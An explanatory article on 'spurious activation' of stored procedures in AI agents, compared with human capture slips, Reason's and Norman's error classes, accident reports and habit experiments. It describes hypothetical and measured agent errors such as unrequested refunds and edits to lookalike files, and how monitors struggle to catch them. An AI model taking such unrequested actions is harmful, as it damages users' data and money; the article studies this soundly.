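# Spurious activation of stored procedures in AI agents with procedural memory

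## Stored procedures, their triggers and the ways a trigger can fail

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works toward a goal over many steps, calling tools and reading the results. Many agents now keep reusable routines, called stored procedures, for recurring jobs such as filling in a PDF form or deploying a website. These are saved as text or code outside the current task. Spurious activation occurs when an agent uses a stored procedure where it does not apply. People make a similar mistake, called a capture slip, when a frequent routine replaces a rarer action they intended, as when someone drives to work on a day off.

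A fictional online shop has a customer-service agent with two stored procedures. The agent uses "issue a refund" dozens of times a day to find an order, check that it qualifies, send the money and tell the customer when to expect it. It uses "answer a question about refunds" far less often. In that procedure, the agent looks up the policy and explains it, and no money moves. A customer with a recent order writes, "Do you give refunds on sale items?" The customer only wants to know the policy, but the word "refund" is a strong cue, a feature of the situation that brings up a stored procedure, and hundreds of earlier messages with that word ended in a refund. A trigger is the condition or description that the system matches against the situation to decide whether to use a procedure. These two procedures are near neighbours, which means that their triggers look alike but their jobs differ. Real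 products come close to this example. Intercom's *Practical examples of Fin Procedures*, a help page for the customer-service agent Fin, includes a returns procedure in which Fin asks whether the customer wants a refund or an exchange and, for a refund, runs an action named Process_Refund.

### What agents store

Psychologists separate declarative memory, which holds facts and events, from procedural memory, which holds knowledge of how to do things. For example, knowing that sale items can't be refunded is declarative, while knowing the steps for issuing a refund is procedural. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, takes the distinction from ACT-R, a theory of human cognition in which procedural memory consists of rules that pair a condition with an action. When the condition holds, the rule can fire without the person having to reason out the steps. *Learning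 to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the human categories only as terms for comparing designs, and cautions against reading them as evidence that a language model's memory is equivalent to a person's.

Spurious activation starts in the condition half of the pair. Jiang and colleagues define a skill as S = (C, π, T, R). C is the applicability condition, which takes the current observation and goal and returns 1 or 0. π is the policy (the steps), T is the condition for stopping, and R is the interface through which other programs call the skill. Many systems replace C with a score between 0 and 1 and apply a cut-off. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) splits C into an activation condition, which fires the skill, and a set of preconditions that the situation has to meet. The split is useful because either can hold without the other. In a running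 system, a rough test, often a sentence or two of English, stands in for the activation condition. A spurious activation occurs when that test returns 1 although the preconditions fail.

In coding agents, stored procedures are usually text skills. A text skill is a folder containing a file, SKILL.md, that opens with the skill's name and a description of when to use it, then gives instructions in ordinary prose. The folder can also hold templates, reference documents and scripts. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, cite a count of public skills that rose from 2,179 on January 16, 2026 to 40,285 on February 5. The model has to interpret a text skill's steps, so it can adapt them or drop them halfway.

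Other procedures are workflows drawn from past runs. An agent or a separate program finds a sequence of steps that worked in the records of completed tasks and saves a general version. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, did this with each new task it solved. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a command that gets a project's application running from a clean environment, then saves the working install commands and launch script for later agents to use.

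The trigger tends to be the weak point of such a workflow, because the system has to infer when to use the workflow from the cases it has seen. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes the resulting failure, where an agent replays a skill from one successful run in a situation that the skill no longer fits. If the shop's agent had built "issue a refund" from fifty conversations in which a customer wrote "refund" and got one, it would have no examples to help it tell a request for a refund from a question about refunds.

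A stored procedure can also be an executable script, a program that carries out the steps without the model reasoning through them. The same input gives the same output, so ordinary software tests work on it, but it breaks when a website or interface it uses changes. One reason to use scripts is to reduce how much text the model generates. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja (2026) found that 95.3% to 97.2% of the text agents generated for repeated database questions went into working out a plan that never changed. They turn such plans into scripts and call the result a habit. They say they borrow the structure of human habit but don't claim that the underlying process is similar.

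These forms overlap a good deal. Voyager's entries were code from past runs, and many text skills include a script for the intricate steps.

### Four routes to activation

In most coding agents, the model chooses from the library, the set of stored procedures available to it. When a session starts, the harness (the software around the model that assembles its input) copies the name and description of every installed skill into the model's standing instructions, as Anthropic explains in an engineering post. The model compares the user's request with these descriptions while it plans the work, and if a skill seems relevant, it opens the full SKILL.md and follows the instructions. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026), a plan for a 20,400-trial experiment on skill use, lists Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Pi as current harnesses that load skills this way. In Claude Code,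 the full text then stays in the conversation for the rest of the session, even after the user moves on to something else.

The model thus chooses a skill from its name and description, before it has seen the skill's instructions. A warning in the body ("do not use this for policy questions") comes too late to affect the choice, and Lee and colleagues point out that editing only the body cannot change it. According to Agent Skills, the website that documents the format, a skill with too thin a description will not load when it should, and one with too broad a description will load when it shouldn't. "Handles refunds" is too broad because it fits both a customer who wants a refund and one who only has a question about refunds. Lee and colleagues also cite a study in which 26.4% of skills from public GitHub repositories had no description. Liu and colleagues call this way of choosing a skill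 implicit routing, because it happens alongside the rest of the task and not in a separate stage.

An embedding search can narrow the choice of stored procedures. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system computes an embedding for each procedure's description in advance, compares these with the embedding of the incoming request, and returns the few closest matches. Voyager retrieved its routines this way. Liu and colleagues tested the method as a filter that passes five skills to the agent, which must still open a skill before using it.

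Unless the designer sets a minimum score, the search returns its five results even when no procedure fits the request. The tasks in Liu and colleagues' tests needed about 2.5 skills on average, so returning five each time had to include some irrelevant ones. With just ten irrelevant skills in the library, only 47.6% of the returned skills were relevant. Similarity also tracks subject matter better than purpose. "I'd like a refund" and "do you give refunds?" have different purposes, but a search may well place them close together because both are about refunds. In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) used a variant in which the agent decides when to search and writes its own query. A keyword method then puts the full text of the three best matches directly into the model's context.

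A separate classifier or guard can make the decision instead. Weber and Taneja keep several versions of one procedure, from a bare script up to full reasoning by the model. Each script has a guard that tests whether the script covers the input. The system tries the versions in that order and runs the first one whose guard accepts the input. The reasoning version accepts any input, so it handles whatever the guards reject. A guard can also be much cruder. For example, a Claude Code skill can list file patterns, and the model then loads the skill automatically only when it is working with matching files.

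Customer service agents can also use written criteria to decide when to start a procedure. According to Intercom's *Building Fin Procedures*, Fin checks every customer message against the trigger descriptions and starts a procedure when it is confident that the customer's intent matches. Procedure writers can list cases to include and exclude, and add examples of similar but unrelated queries. Intercom's example distinguishes a password reset from general information about login policy, a distinction similar to the one in the refund case.

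Finally, a user can call the procedure by name. In Claude Code, typing /deploy runs the skill of that name. By default the model can also start the skill unasked, but a setting removes the description from the model's context so that only the user can start it. Anthropic recommends this setting for workflows with side effects, such as commits, deployments and outgoing messages: "You don't want Claude deciding to deploy because your code looks ready." The setting prevents the model from starting the skill by misjudgement, but a user can still type a familiar command out of habit.

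### Four possible outcomes

For any one procedure in any one situation there are two things to establish: whether the procedure applies, and whether the agent used it.

| | The agent uses the procedure | The agent does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| **The procedure applies** | Correct activation: a customer asks for money back and "issue a refund" runs | Missed activation: a customer asks for money back and the agent improvises |
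| **The procedure does not apply** | Spurious activation: a customer asks about the policy and "issue a refund" runs | Correct abstention: a customer asks for the opening hours and the agent answers without any procedure |

An agent is often right to use no stored procedure, which is called abstention. Intercom's *Fin Procedures explained* advises against building a procedure for a single question, such as one about business hours, because Fin can answer more flexibly from help articles. A missed activation is not always harmful either. Agent Skills notes that an agent asked to read a PDF may not activate a PDF skill, even when the skill's description matches the request perfectly, because it can do the task with its basic tools.

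An agent that chooses the wrong one of two procedures makes two errors. If it runs "issue a refund" in response to the policy question, the result is a spurious activation of the refund procedure and a missed activation of "answer a question about refunds". A test that records only whether the right procedure ran will log the missed activation but not the spurious one, so it will give the same result for an agent that used no procedure and answered the question well.

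Overall accuracy can also hide the error, particularly when one procedure is needed much more often than a similar one. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 messages about refunds ask for a refund and 100 ask about the policy. An agent that always starts "issue a refund" handles 90% of the messages correctly, but it activates the procedure spuriously on all 100 policy questions, the only messages where that error was possible. Two separate rates are therefore more informative: how often the agent uses the procedure when it does not apply, and how often it fails to use it when it does.

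Measuring the first of those rates requires well-chosen negative cases. Agent Skills suggests writing about twenty test requests for each skill, roughly half of which should activate it, and running each request three times because results can vary. For a skill that analyses CSV files (plain-text tables), a request for a Fibonacci function is a useless negative case. A request to update the formulas in an Excel budget is a good one because it shares vocabulary with the skill but needs different work. Someone still has to judge which requests should activate the skill. An evaluator can tell from a log of the run that an agent opened a skill, but, as Lee and colleagues observe, deciding whether it should have done so requires assessing relevance.

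Spurious activation matters for safety because a stored procedure carries authority, runs quickly and repeats its error exactly. A Claude Code skill, for example, can pre-approve tools so that the agent uses them without asking the user. Badhe and colleagues would let a skill fire only if the current context permits every tool it declares. This is a sensible rule against stolen privileges, but it doesn't help in the refund case, because the shop's agent has permission to issue refunds. Speed removes the pause in which somebody might notice the error. Weber and Taneja point out that a guard that wrongly sends a case to the reasoning model only uses some extra computation, whereas one that wrongly sends a case to a script triggers actions meant for a different situation, with no reasoning step to expose the mismatch. The error also recurs, since a script that refunds one customer who asked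 about the policy will refund the next customer who asks in the same words.

### From retrieval to harm

Several steps separate a bad match from a bad outcome, and studies of agents measure different ones. A system has retrieved a procedure when it appears among the candidates, and has loaded it when the full instructions enter the model's context. The agent has followed the procedure when its actions or answer reflect those instructions. The procedure is harmful when the result is worse than it would have been without it. Each of these can happen without the next. With the policy question, a search may rank "issue a refund" first, but the agent may not open it. The agent may open it, read that it is for customers who have requested their money, and not follow it. Or it may look up the order, then correct its mistake and answer the question a few seconds late.

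Agents often fail to load suitable skills even after a search has found them. *Imagine Before Acting* (2026) attributes this to a mismatch in wording that leaves the connection between subtask and skill implicit, since a subtask specifies what the agent has to accomplish and a skill description specifies a capability. Liu and colleagues measured how often models loaded skills in a simple setting, where the library held only the skills each task needed. Three open-weight models loaded 73.6% of those skills on average, and in 9.3% of runs they loaded none.

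An agent may also load a skill without following it. Cho and Park gave agents short programming problems and a search tool that returned whole skills, so retrieving a skill also loaded it. In one sample of 80 problems, DeepSeek-V3.2, by now an old model, retrieved a skill every time, but only 18.8% of its answers contained a name or code pattern from the skill. This measure is crude because an answer can use a skill's idea without its wording. A second language model reviewed 233 such runs and found more use, judging that 89 used the skill appropriately, but it found no clear use in 129. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a skill seems to lose its influence in a longer session, its text is usually still in the conversation and the model is choosing other approaches.

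Harm is the hardest link to establish because an agent that fails with a skill loaded might have failed without it, so a comparison run is needed. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) hold the task, the model, the starting files and the automatic checks fixed and change only the skill, by removing it or replacing it with another on the same subject. They count a functional failure when the run under study fails and the comparison run passes. If both pass, they count an efficiency regression when the run under study took more text and more time than the comparison run, and more than twice as much of at least one. Cho and Park use a similar pairing. They define a harmful flip as a problem the agent solves without access to skills but fails with access, and a helpful flip as the reverse. Interference is a change for the worse that a loaded procedure causes. A procedure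 that does apply to the task can also cause it, for instance by prescribing needless checks.

The links do not always occur in order. In 29 of DeepSeek-V3.2's 45 harmful flips, the model used to label the runs detected no sign that the answer had used the skill. The added text may have distracted DeepSeek-V3.2, or the two runs may have differed by chance. Running a script, by contrast, means following it, so once a guard has let the policy question through to a refund script, the agent has no later chance to ignore the instructions.

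## Diaries, accident reports and the error taxonomies built on them

Capture slips are hard to observe directly because any one person makes few of them, and people tend to pay more attention than usual when they know a researcher is watching. Psychologists therefore began by collecting written reports. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined about 1,000 incidents, 200 from his own collection and the rest from the British psychologist James Reason, studies of pilot error and official accident reports. In one incident, a person who had recently played cards was counting pages at a copying machine and went on from 10 to "Jack, Queen, King".

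Clark's 2007 thesis, *Inducing Slips of Action*, describes two studies in which Reason asked volunteers to keep diaries. In the first, 35 people wrote down what they had meant to do, what they did instead, and when and in what circumstances it happened. They reported 433 incidents, about 12 each. In the second, 63 people also answered questions about their state of mind and their surroundings. Reason sorted the slips into needless repetitions, actions on the wrong object, actions that intruded from elsewhere and omissions. Slips were most frequent in highly practised activities, and most came at points where the person had to decide how to proceed.

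In "The Nature and Varieties of Human Error", a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, Reason (2008) estimates that about 40% of absent-minded slips are "strong habit intrusions", his term for capture slips. He names three conditions that promote slips in general: a routine task in familiar surroundings, attention taken up by worry or distraction, and a change in the plan or the surroundings. One of his diarists meant to get the car out, but on the way through the back porch put on boots and a jacket as if to work in the garden.

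The evidence for these conditions is weaker than it looks, because the diaries do not record how many actions went right. People spend much of the day in kitchens and offices doing things they have done before, so many slips would happen there even if familiarity made no difference. Reason also found that slips peaked just before noon and between five and seven o'clock, but people have more chances to slip when they do more, and Clark notes that these were the busiest periods. The link between capture slips and a change of plan is partly a matter of definition, since a habit can replace an intended action only when the two differ. The evidence for distraction comes from what people remembered of their own state of mind.

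Diaries are also a poor measure of how often people slip. In *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals* (2007), a replication of Reason's work, 189 volunteers recorded an average of 6.4 slips in a week. Training slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission give a human average of five or six errors an hour, or about 600 in a week of 16-hour days. The slides' figure covers errors of every kind, while the diaries include only slips that the volunteers noticed and wrote down. According to the slides, stress can raise the error rate dramatically, but the volunteers' perceived stress did not correlate with their number of slips. This is weak evidence against an effect, since people under stress may record fewer of the slips they make.

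Norman gave no percentages for his collection because he thought they would mislead, since observers choose what to record and it is sometimes unclear what counts as an error. Reason's 40% is likewise best read as a share of reported slips. Some slips are also easier to miss than others. Someone who puts on gardening boots by mistake will soon notice, but someone who forgets both an action and the intention behind it has little to alert them. Diaries therefore probably undercount omissions, which Reason already considers the most frequent type of error.

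### Norman's classes of slip

Norman classifies slips by where the fault arises between intention and action. He assumes that schemas, which are organised units of memory, control familiar actions, and that several schemas can be active at once. Each schema has conditions that trigger it, and a partial match with these conditions can be enough.

In a capture error, a familiar habit replaces the intended sequence. Norman's example comes from William James, who wrote in 1890 of absent-minded people who go to the bedroom to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another and end up in bed. Changing for dinner and going to bed begin with the same few movements, and at a later hour those movements usually lead to bed.

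A description error occurs when the intention is right but the person's mental description of the act is too loose to single out the correct object. One person put the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup with the same size of opening. Another threw a dirty T-shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which was in a different room. Habit does not explain the second error, since people do not routinely throw shirts into toilets.

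In a data-driven error, something in the surroundings triggers the action. A man who had just assigned a room to a visitor stood outside it, decided to phone the department secretary with the room number, and dialled that number instead of her phone number. He knew her number well, because it had been his own for four years. A fresh cue overrode a strong habit, the reverse of what happens in a capture error.

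In associative activation, one idea brings up another that is linked to it in memory, even if the two actions have no similar steps. Norman found this mostly in speech. Someone recommending a place to see the stars said "Lick Observatory" while picturing Palomar Observatory. The speaker saw no obvious cause in the conversation, but had lived for several years in the part of California where Lick is.

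Finally, an intention can lose activation before the person has carried it out, while the rest of the sequence continues. One of Norman's informants stood staring into the refrigerator, wondering why. Another walked to the bedroom, forgot the reason, and remembered it after going back to the dining room and seeing a pair of dirty glasses.

Many incidents fit more than one class, and a diary entry can suggest a cause without establishing it. When an office phone rang, one of Reason's diarists picked up the receiver and bellowed "Come in" at it. Norman lists this as a mode error, an action that would suit a different situation, but he says that capture could also have caused it. He thought that most slips have several causes, and that any way of sorting them depends on a theory of how action works.

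### Reason's three levels and the misapplied rule

In all these slips, people do something other than what they intended, whereas in a mistake they do what they intended but the plan is wrong. Reason combined this distinction with three levels of performance proposed by Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer. De Montfort University's *Types of Error* defines skill-based behaviour as carrying out highly automated procedures, rule-based behaviour as applying stored rules to situations the person has learned to recognise, and knowledge-based behaviour as having to work out what the situation is and what to do.

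Reason illustrates the levels with errors in medicine. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a skill-based slip. One who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney problems has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who does not adjust the dose, because they do not know that kidney disease requires it, has made a knowledge-based mistake.

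In a rule-based mistake, a person misapplies a good rule, applies a bad one, or fails to apply a good one. Spurious activation most resembles misapplying a good rule. Reason's example is a family doctor who misses meningitis in a child with a fever during a flu epidemic. "Fever during an epidemic means flu" is a good rule, and it will have been right for most of the children the doctor saw that week.

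Reason's 1990 taxonomy, as listed in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, gives several circumstances in which people misapply good rules. One is the first exception, when a person first encounters a case that a reliable rule does not cover. Others are information overload, countersigns, nonsigns, and the strength of the rule, which grows with each success. A sign is a feature that meets some or all of a rule's conditions, a countersign shows that the rule does not apply, and a nonsign bears on no rule and only adds noise. When a doctor sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic, the fever and the epidemic are signs of flu, a stiff neck is a countersign, and the child's new shoes are a nonsign.

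The message to the online shop, "Do you give refunds on sale items?", has the same structure. "Refunds" is a sign for the procedure "issue a refund". The question form and the lack of any request for money back are countersigns, and a friendly greeting would be a nonsign. If a trigger description lists only signs, the agent has no way to recognise the exception. People can overlook even countersigns they know, because a strong rule has so often been right. The Josie King Foundation's *Types of Errors* uses the phrase "strong but wrong" for behaviour that fits past practice but not present circumstances.

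### Accident reports and the Taser cases

Accident reports record errors with serious consequences, which diaries lack. In the summer of 1982 a double-decker bus in Wales lost its top deck under a low railway bridge, and six people died. The driver had taken a route he normally drove in a single-decker. He told the inquest that he had not been thinking of the bus as a double-decker. Reason treats this as a strong habit intrusion, and says that such intrusions have also been implicated in train crashes at Ludlow in 1956 and Lewisham in 1957 and in the runway collision at Tenerife in 1977. The bus accident could equally be what Norman calls a mode error, since the route was right for the vehicle the driver had in mind.

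Accident reports are a biased sample, because investigators write them when something has gone badly wrong. Reason stresses that an outcome's severity depends mostly on the circumstances, not on the psychology of the error. The same kind of slip that leads someone to turn on a kettle instead of a toaster can contribute to a disaster in a nuclear power plant. The reports therefore don't show how often the same slip did no harm, or whether it is more likely in dangerous work.

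Several American police shootings have brought capture slips into court. On New Year's Day 2009 Johannes Mehserle, a transit police officer in the San Francisco Bay Area, shot and killed Oscar Grant III while detaining him. Mehserle said he had meant to use his Taser but drew his handgun by accident. Bill Lewinski, a consultant on police use of force who worked for the defence, explained the shooting as "slips and capture". Robert Bates, a reserve deputy in Tulsa, offered the same explanation after killing Eric Harris in 2015, and it came up again after a police officer shot Daunte Wright in 2021.

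The explanation is possible, and it would fit the definition of a capture slip if the officer had drawn the handgun far more often than the Taser and the two draws began with similar movements. Training records and the position of the holsters could help settle both points, but not what the officer intended, which is known mainly from his own account. A defendant has much more to gain by inventing a slip than a diarist does. Lewinski published his account of the theory after he had begun work on Mehserle's defence, and his record in police shooting cases has drawn criticism.

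Diary studies mostly concern routine activities with little at stake, so applying their findings to a violent arrest is an extrapolation. Drawing the wrong weapon could also be a description error rather than a capture slip, because an intention no more specific than "draw the weapon with the pistol grip" could lead to either weapon, however often the officer had practised with each. Calling the shooting a slip would not settle who was responsible for it either. A jury acquitted Mehserle of voluntary manslaughter but convicted him of involuntary manslaughter. These cases are best treated as reports of possible capture slips whose cause is disputed.

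### Counterparts in agents

The classes of human error are useful for agents if they lead to different predictions. In the table below, the file error comes from a test of agents, and the other agent cases are hypothetical examples from the online shop.

| Human error | Counterpart in an agent | Observation that would tell it from its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Capture slip | After hundreds of refunds, "issue a refund" runs on a question about the policy | The error becomes rarer when the agent has fewer past refunds to draw on, with the request and the triggers unchanged |
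| Description error | The agent edits last year's budget file instead of this year's | The error becomes rarer when the files have clearly different names, however often the agent has used each |
| Data-driven error | The agent opens a help page headed "Refunds" while tracking a parcel, and starts a refund | The error stops when the heading changes, with the customer's request unchanged |
| Associative activation | A customer reports a late parcel, and the agent starts a refund because the two often go together | The error occurs although nothing in the request or on the screen matches the trigger |
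| Loss of activation | Late in a long conversation, the agent finishes a return but forgets the exchange that the customer wanted | A reminder of the original request prevents the error |
| Misapplied good rule | The agent reasons that a policy question calls for "issue a refund", and follows that procedure | The agent's stated plan and its actions agree, but neither fits the request |

An error counts as capture only if past use of a procedure affected the present choice, and in many agents past use has no obvious way to do that. A skill's description is the same after 500 uses as after one, and a new session may start with no record of earlier ones. Past use can still affect the choice through earlier turns in the same conversation, a workflow built from previous runs, a search that favours popular procedures, or the model's training. If none of these applies, an agent that picks a similar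 but wrong procedure has made something more like a description error, even if it picked the more popular procedure.

*WorldBench*, a set of 1,600 office tasks in seven languages, illustrates the difference. Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave agents folders of spreadsheets, documents and messages, and added 15 to 20 distractors to each, such as outdated copies and files with similar names. They checked whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had left every other file alone. The best of the nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, now an older model, met both conditions in 49.2% of tasks. It completed 59.3% when damage to other files was ignored.

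The researchers read 400 failed runs and sorted them by error. In the largest group, 24.6% of the runs, the agent edited a file whose name resembled the target's. In a task about budget_2024.xlsx, for instance, the agent also changed budget_2023.xlsx. In an Italian task, the agent had to mark a building case as expired in the current year's register of deadlines. It wrote the status into an old copy of the register, then found the current one and made the same change there. This run would have passed a check of the target file alone.

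Ranaldi and colleagues call this pattern "distractor capture", but in Norman's terms it is a description error. Each task started with a fresh copy of the folder, so the agent had not built up a habit of editing the old register. More likely, its working description of the target, something like "the register of deadlines", fitted both files, much as "the container with the round opening" fits both a sugar bowl and a coffee cup. The instruction specified the current year, so the agent lost or failed to use that detail. It may also have wrongly judged the old file to be current, which would make the error a mistake rather than a slip.

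The 24.6% is a share of failed runs in folders that the researchers had filled with lookalikes, so it does not estimate how often agents edit the wrong file in ordinary work. The tasks also did not test a choice between stored procedures. However, agents confused similar names without any history of frequent use, so a wrongly chosen skill is not necessarily a capture slip.

### Slip or mistake?

Suppose an agent reads a skill's description, judges the skill relevant, opens it and follows the instructions. If the skill doesn't apply, the agent still did what it intended, but its judgement was wrong, so the error is a misapplied rule. Most spurious activations of text skills are probably of this kind, because the model can consider whether the skill fits at least twice, when it reads the description and when it reads the full text.

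A script that starts as soon as a pattern matches, with no reasoning in between, is closer to a slip, because a partial match triggers a fixed sequence and nothing checks that sequence against the purpose while it runs. But a slip departs from the person's own intention, and a system that goes straight from a match to a script may never have formed an intention. In that case, its action departs only from what the customer wanted. The clearest slip in Norman's sense would be an agent that writes "the customer is asking about the policy, so I will look it up" and then calls the refund procedure.

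Both errors may have the same source, because a language model may judge relevance by little more than matching words. Reason describes people as "furious pattern matchers" at the level of rules too. But the classification does not require a claim about what goes on inside the model. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort agents' errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution, and say that these categories describe observable flaws without implying a human-like mind. With the policy question, an agent could overlook the words "do you", misread the question as a request, or understand it but choose the wrong procedure. It could also choose the right procedure but call the wrong one, which is the only one of these four errors that is plainly a slip.

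The distinction matters most for detection. A monitor can find a slip by comparing the agent's plan with its actions, because the two don't match. If the agent instead misapplies a rule and chooses the refund procedure when it shouldn't, its plan and log both contain that procedure and every step succeeds. The monitor then has to reread the customer's message and judge independently what it called for. Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, writes that people's mistakes are likewise much harder to detect than their slips and can go unnoticed for long periods. Even after somebody finds one, people may disagree about whether it was a mistake.

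A check can also fail because it is made at the wrong level. Norman describes a van driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window", and repeated the request through several rounds of confusion. Norman suggests that the driver was monitoring whether the word came out properly rather than whether it was the right word. Similarly, a refund script may confirm that the order exists, the payment went through and the customer received an email without testing whether the customer asked for a refund.

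People sometimes notice a slip while they are making it. Sellen and Norman (1992), in *The Psychology of Slips*, quote someone who meant only to lock the door but also fastened the chain, knowing all the while that this was not the plan. A model that carries out a text skill step by step could in principle notice such an error and stop, but if the skill is a script that runs without the model, its guard has to catch the error before the script starts.

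Unlike diary researchers, agent developers can use software to record every action, including errors that nobody noticed and occasions when nothing went wrong. They can therefore calculate error rates, provided that somebody judges when each procedure should have run. Public incident reports are much less informative. Ezell and colleagues point out that existing databases rely on news stories and voluntary reports, and lack the prompts, reasoning traces and tool records needed to distinguish causes. They recommend that developers keep these records and make them available to investigators. Even a full log leaves some doubt about causes, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action.

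Automatic monitors cannot yet reliably replace an investigator. In *HelpMeOut*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated 20,000 episodes of people doing household tasks, 12,000 of which contained errors. The errors came from nine categories used in research on patients with brain injuries and dementia, including capture, omission and the use of a wrong object. At each step, a monitor received the task name, the starting scene and the actions so far, and had to report whether something had gone wrong. Frontier language models were poor at identifying the step where an error occurred and at flagging errors in time. The episodes simulate people rather than agents with stored procedures, but the timing problem is likely to apply to agents too. A monitor can detect a wrong tool at its first use, but it can confirm an omission only when the person declares the task finished. Similarly, it could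 catch an agent's spurious refund at the first wrong call, but might have to wait until the end of the run to confirm that a needed procedure had never started.

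## Laboratory experiments that induce the error

Laboratory experimenters can vary practice, haste and distraction one at a time and count successes as well as slips, which isn't possible in a diary study. But the tasks are short and artificial, and a few thousand key presses may be a poor substitute for years of driving to work. Five designs isolate the effects of practice, time pressure, the timing of an interruption, failure to drop a finished intention, and superficial cues.

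### Luchins's water jars

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published an experiment in which people had to measure out a given amount of water using three jars of known size, A, B and C. The series had 11 problems, according to *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (2023). In an early problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the goal is 100. The solver fills B, then pours from it into A once and into C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. The same rule, B − A − 2C, solves the next few problems.

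Later problems can be solved by a shorter method. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a goal of 20, the rule still works (49 − 23 − 6 = 20), but it is quicker to fill jar A and pour off enough to fill jar C (23 − 3 = 20). With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a goal of 25, only the shorter method works (28 − 3 = 25), because the rule gives 76 − 28 − 6 = 42.

Most people who had practised the long rule kept using it on problems where both methods worked, and many of them got stuck on problems where only the short method worked. People who had skipped the practice problems nearly always found the short method. Both groups saw the same jars, so practice made the difference, and about five successes in a single session were enough to produce the effect. Luchins called it *Einstellung*, German for "set" or "attitude". He also had some people write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later problems.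 This helped, but many of them still used the long rule. Later researchers replicated his findings.

Only the problem with a goal of 25 corresponds to spurious activation. When the goal is 20, the rule works but wastes effort. The error is closer to what Reason calls misapplying a good rule than to a slip, because the solver intends to use the rule. The practice is so brief that the experiment is better evidence about the influence of a recent success than about a routine built up over years.

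### Actions that have lost their purpose

Someone who drives to the office on a day off is doing something that no longer has a point. Psychologists create this situation with outcome devaluation, a method they first used with rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. The rat can then press the lever again, but no food arrives, so it can't learn anything new. Rats press less after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. Many psychologists define a habit by this persistence.

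The slips-of-action test adapts the method to people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) had 43 people learn which of two keys to press for each of four symbols. A correct press earned a coin specific to that symbol. Participants practised two of the symbols 160 times each over three days, and the other two 32 times each on the last day. The experimenters then announced a stock market crash that made some of the coins worthless. Each symbol appeared for one second, and participants had to press for those whose coins still had value and hold back for the rest. The amount of practice made no detectable difference to how often participants pressed wrongly, although if repetition builds habits, they should have done so more often for the symbols they had practised more.

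Four more experiments failed to produce the effect. In two of them, 146 people in total learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a mild electric shock or an unpleasant noise, and the experimenters then disconnected the source on one side of the body. People cut their responses for that side by about three quarters, and longer training did not reliably make them less flexible. The last two experiments repeated the only earlier study in which habits had grown with training in healthy people, which had 31 volunteers work for snacks. In the New York version, one group pressed a key about 1,900 times on average and the other about 8,600 times over three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more, and both groups reduced their pressing for that snack to a similar degree.

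Other tests of habit have had similar trouble. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, reversed the link between action and reward so that responding prevented the reward, but this didn't reveal habits either. However, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation in a game they played on their phones in daily life. Yet the most engaged players, who had the most training and rewards, were more likely to stay flexible. Repetition can therefore contribute to the error, but it doesn't reliably produce it.

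One possible reason for the failures is that people had time to override their habits. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) limited that time. Their participants learned which response went with each of four stimuli, and the experimenters later swapped two of the responses. On each trial, participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to respond on the fourth, but the stimulus could appear at any moment before it. With enough time to prepare, people gave the new response. With only about 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, they often gave the old one. Practicing for 4 or 20 days increased this error, but only when people had to hurry.

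Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, asked whether time pressure would also reveal habits in a devaluation test. Two groups, of 29 and 28 people, completed the same 1,440 training trials over six days, then had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response. The second group had to learn a new response to two of the four stimuli. With under half a second to prepare, they were right on 64% of the changed trials and 89% of the unchanged ones. On changed trials, they gave the old response 28 percentage points less often when they had more than 1.1 seconds than when they had under half a second.

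The first group had to refrain from pressing when a stimulus led to an outcome that had lost its value. They succeeded about 83% of the time even when most hurried, and extra time hardly helped. This test may hide habits, because people who are short of time tend not to press at all, which counts as success here. After correcting for this, Rafei and colleagues found a small effect of time. They also found that participants' knowledge of which outcome followed which stimulus fell from 93% to 79% between the first and last sessions, so some apparent habits may have been mistakes about the outcome. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that when devaluation doesn't work properly, researchers can mistake deliberate actions for habits. Neither group in the timing study was compared with minimally trained participants, so it is unclear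 how many of the hurried errors came from practice.

Holding back a response is like an agent's decision not to run any stored procedure, and switching responses is like choosing between similar procedures. In these experiments, haste impaired switching more than holding back.

### Interruptions, finished intentions and misleading resemblance

Botvinick and Bylsma (2005), in *Distraction and Action Slips in an Everyday Task*, had people make coffee repeatedly and interrupted them with another task. Some interruptions came in the middle of a subtask, such as adding sugar, and others near its end, just before the person had to move on to the next. People made more errors after an interruption in the middle, which one might not expect given that Reason's diarists made most of their slips at points of decision.

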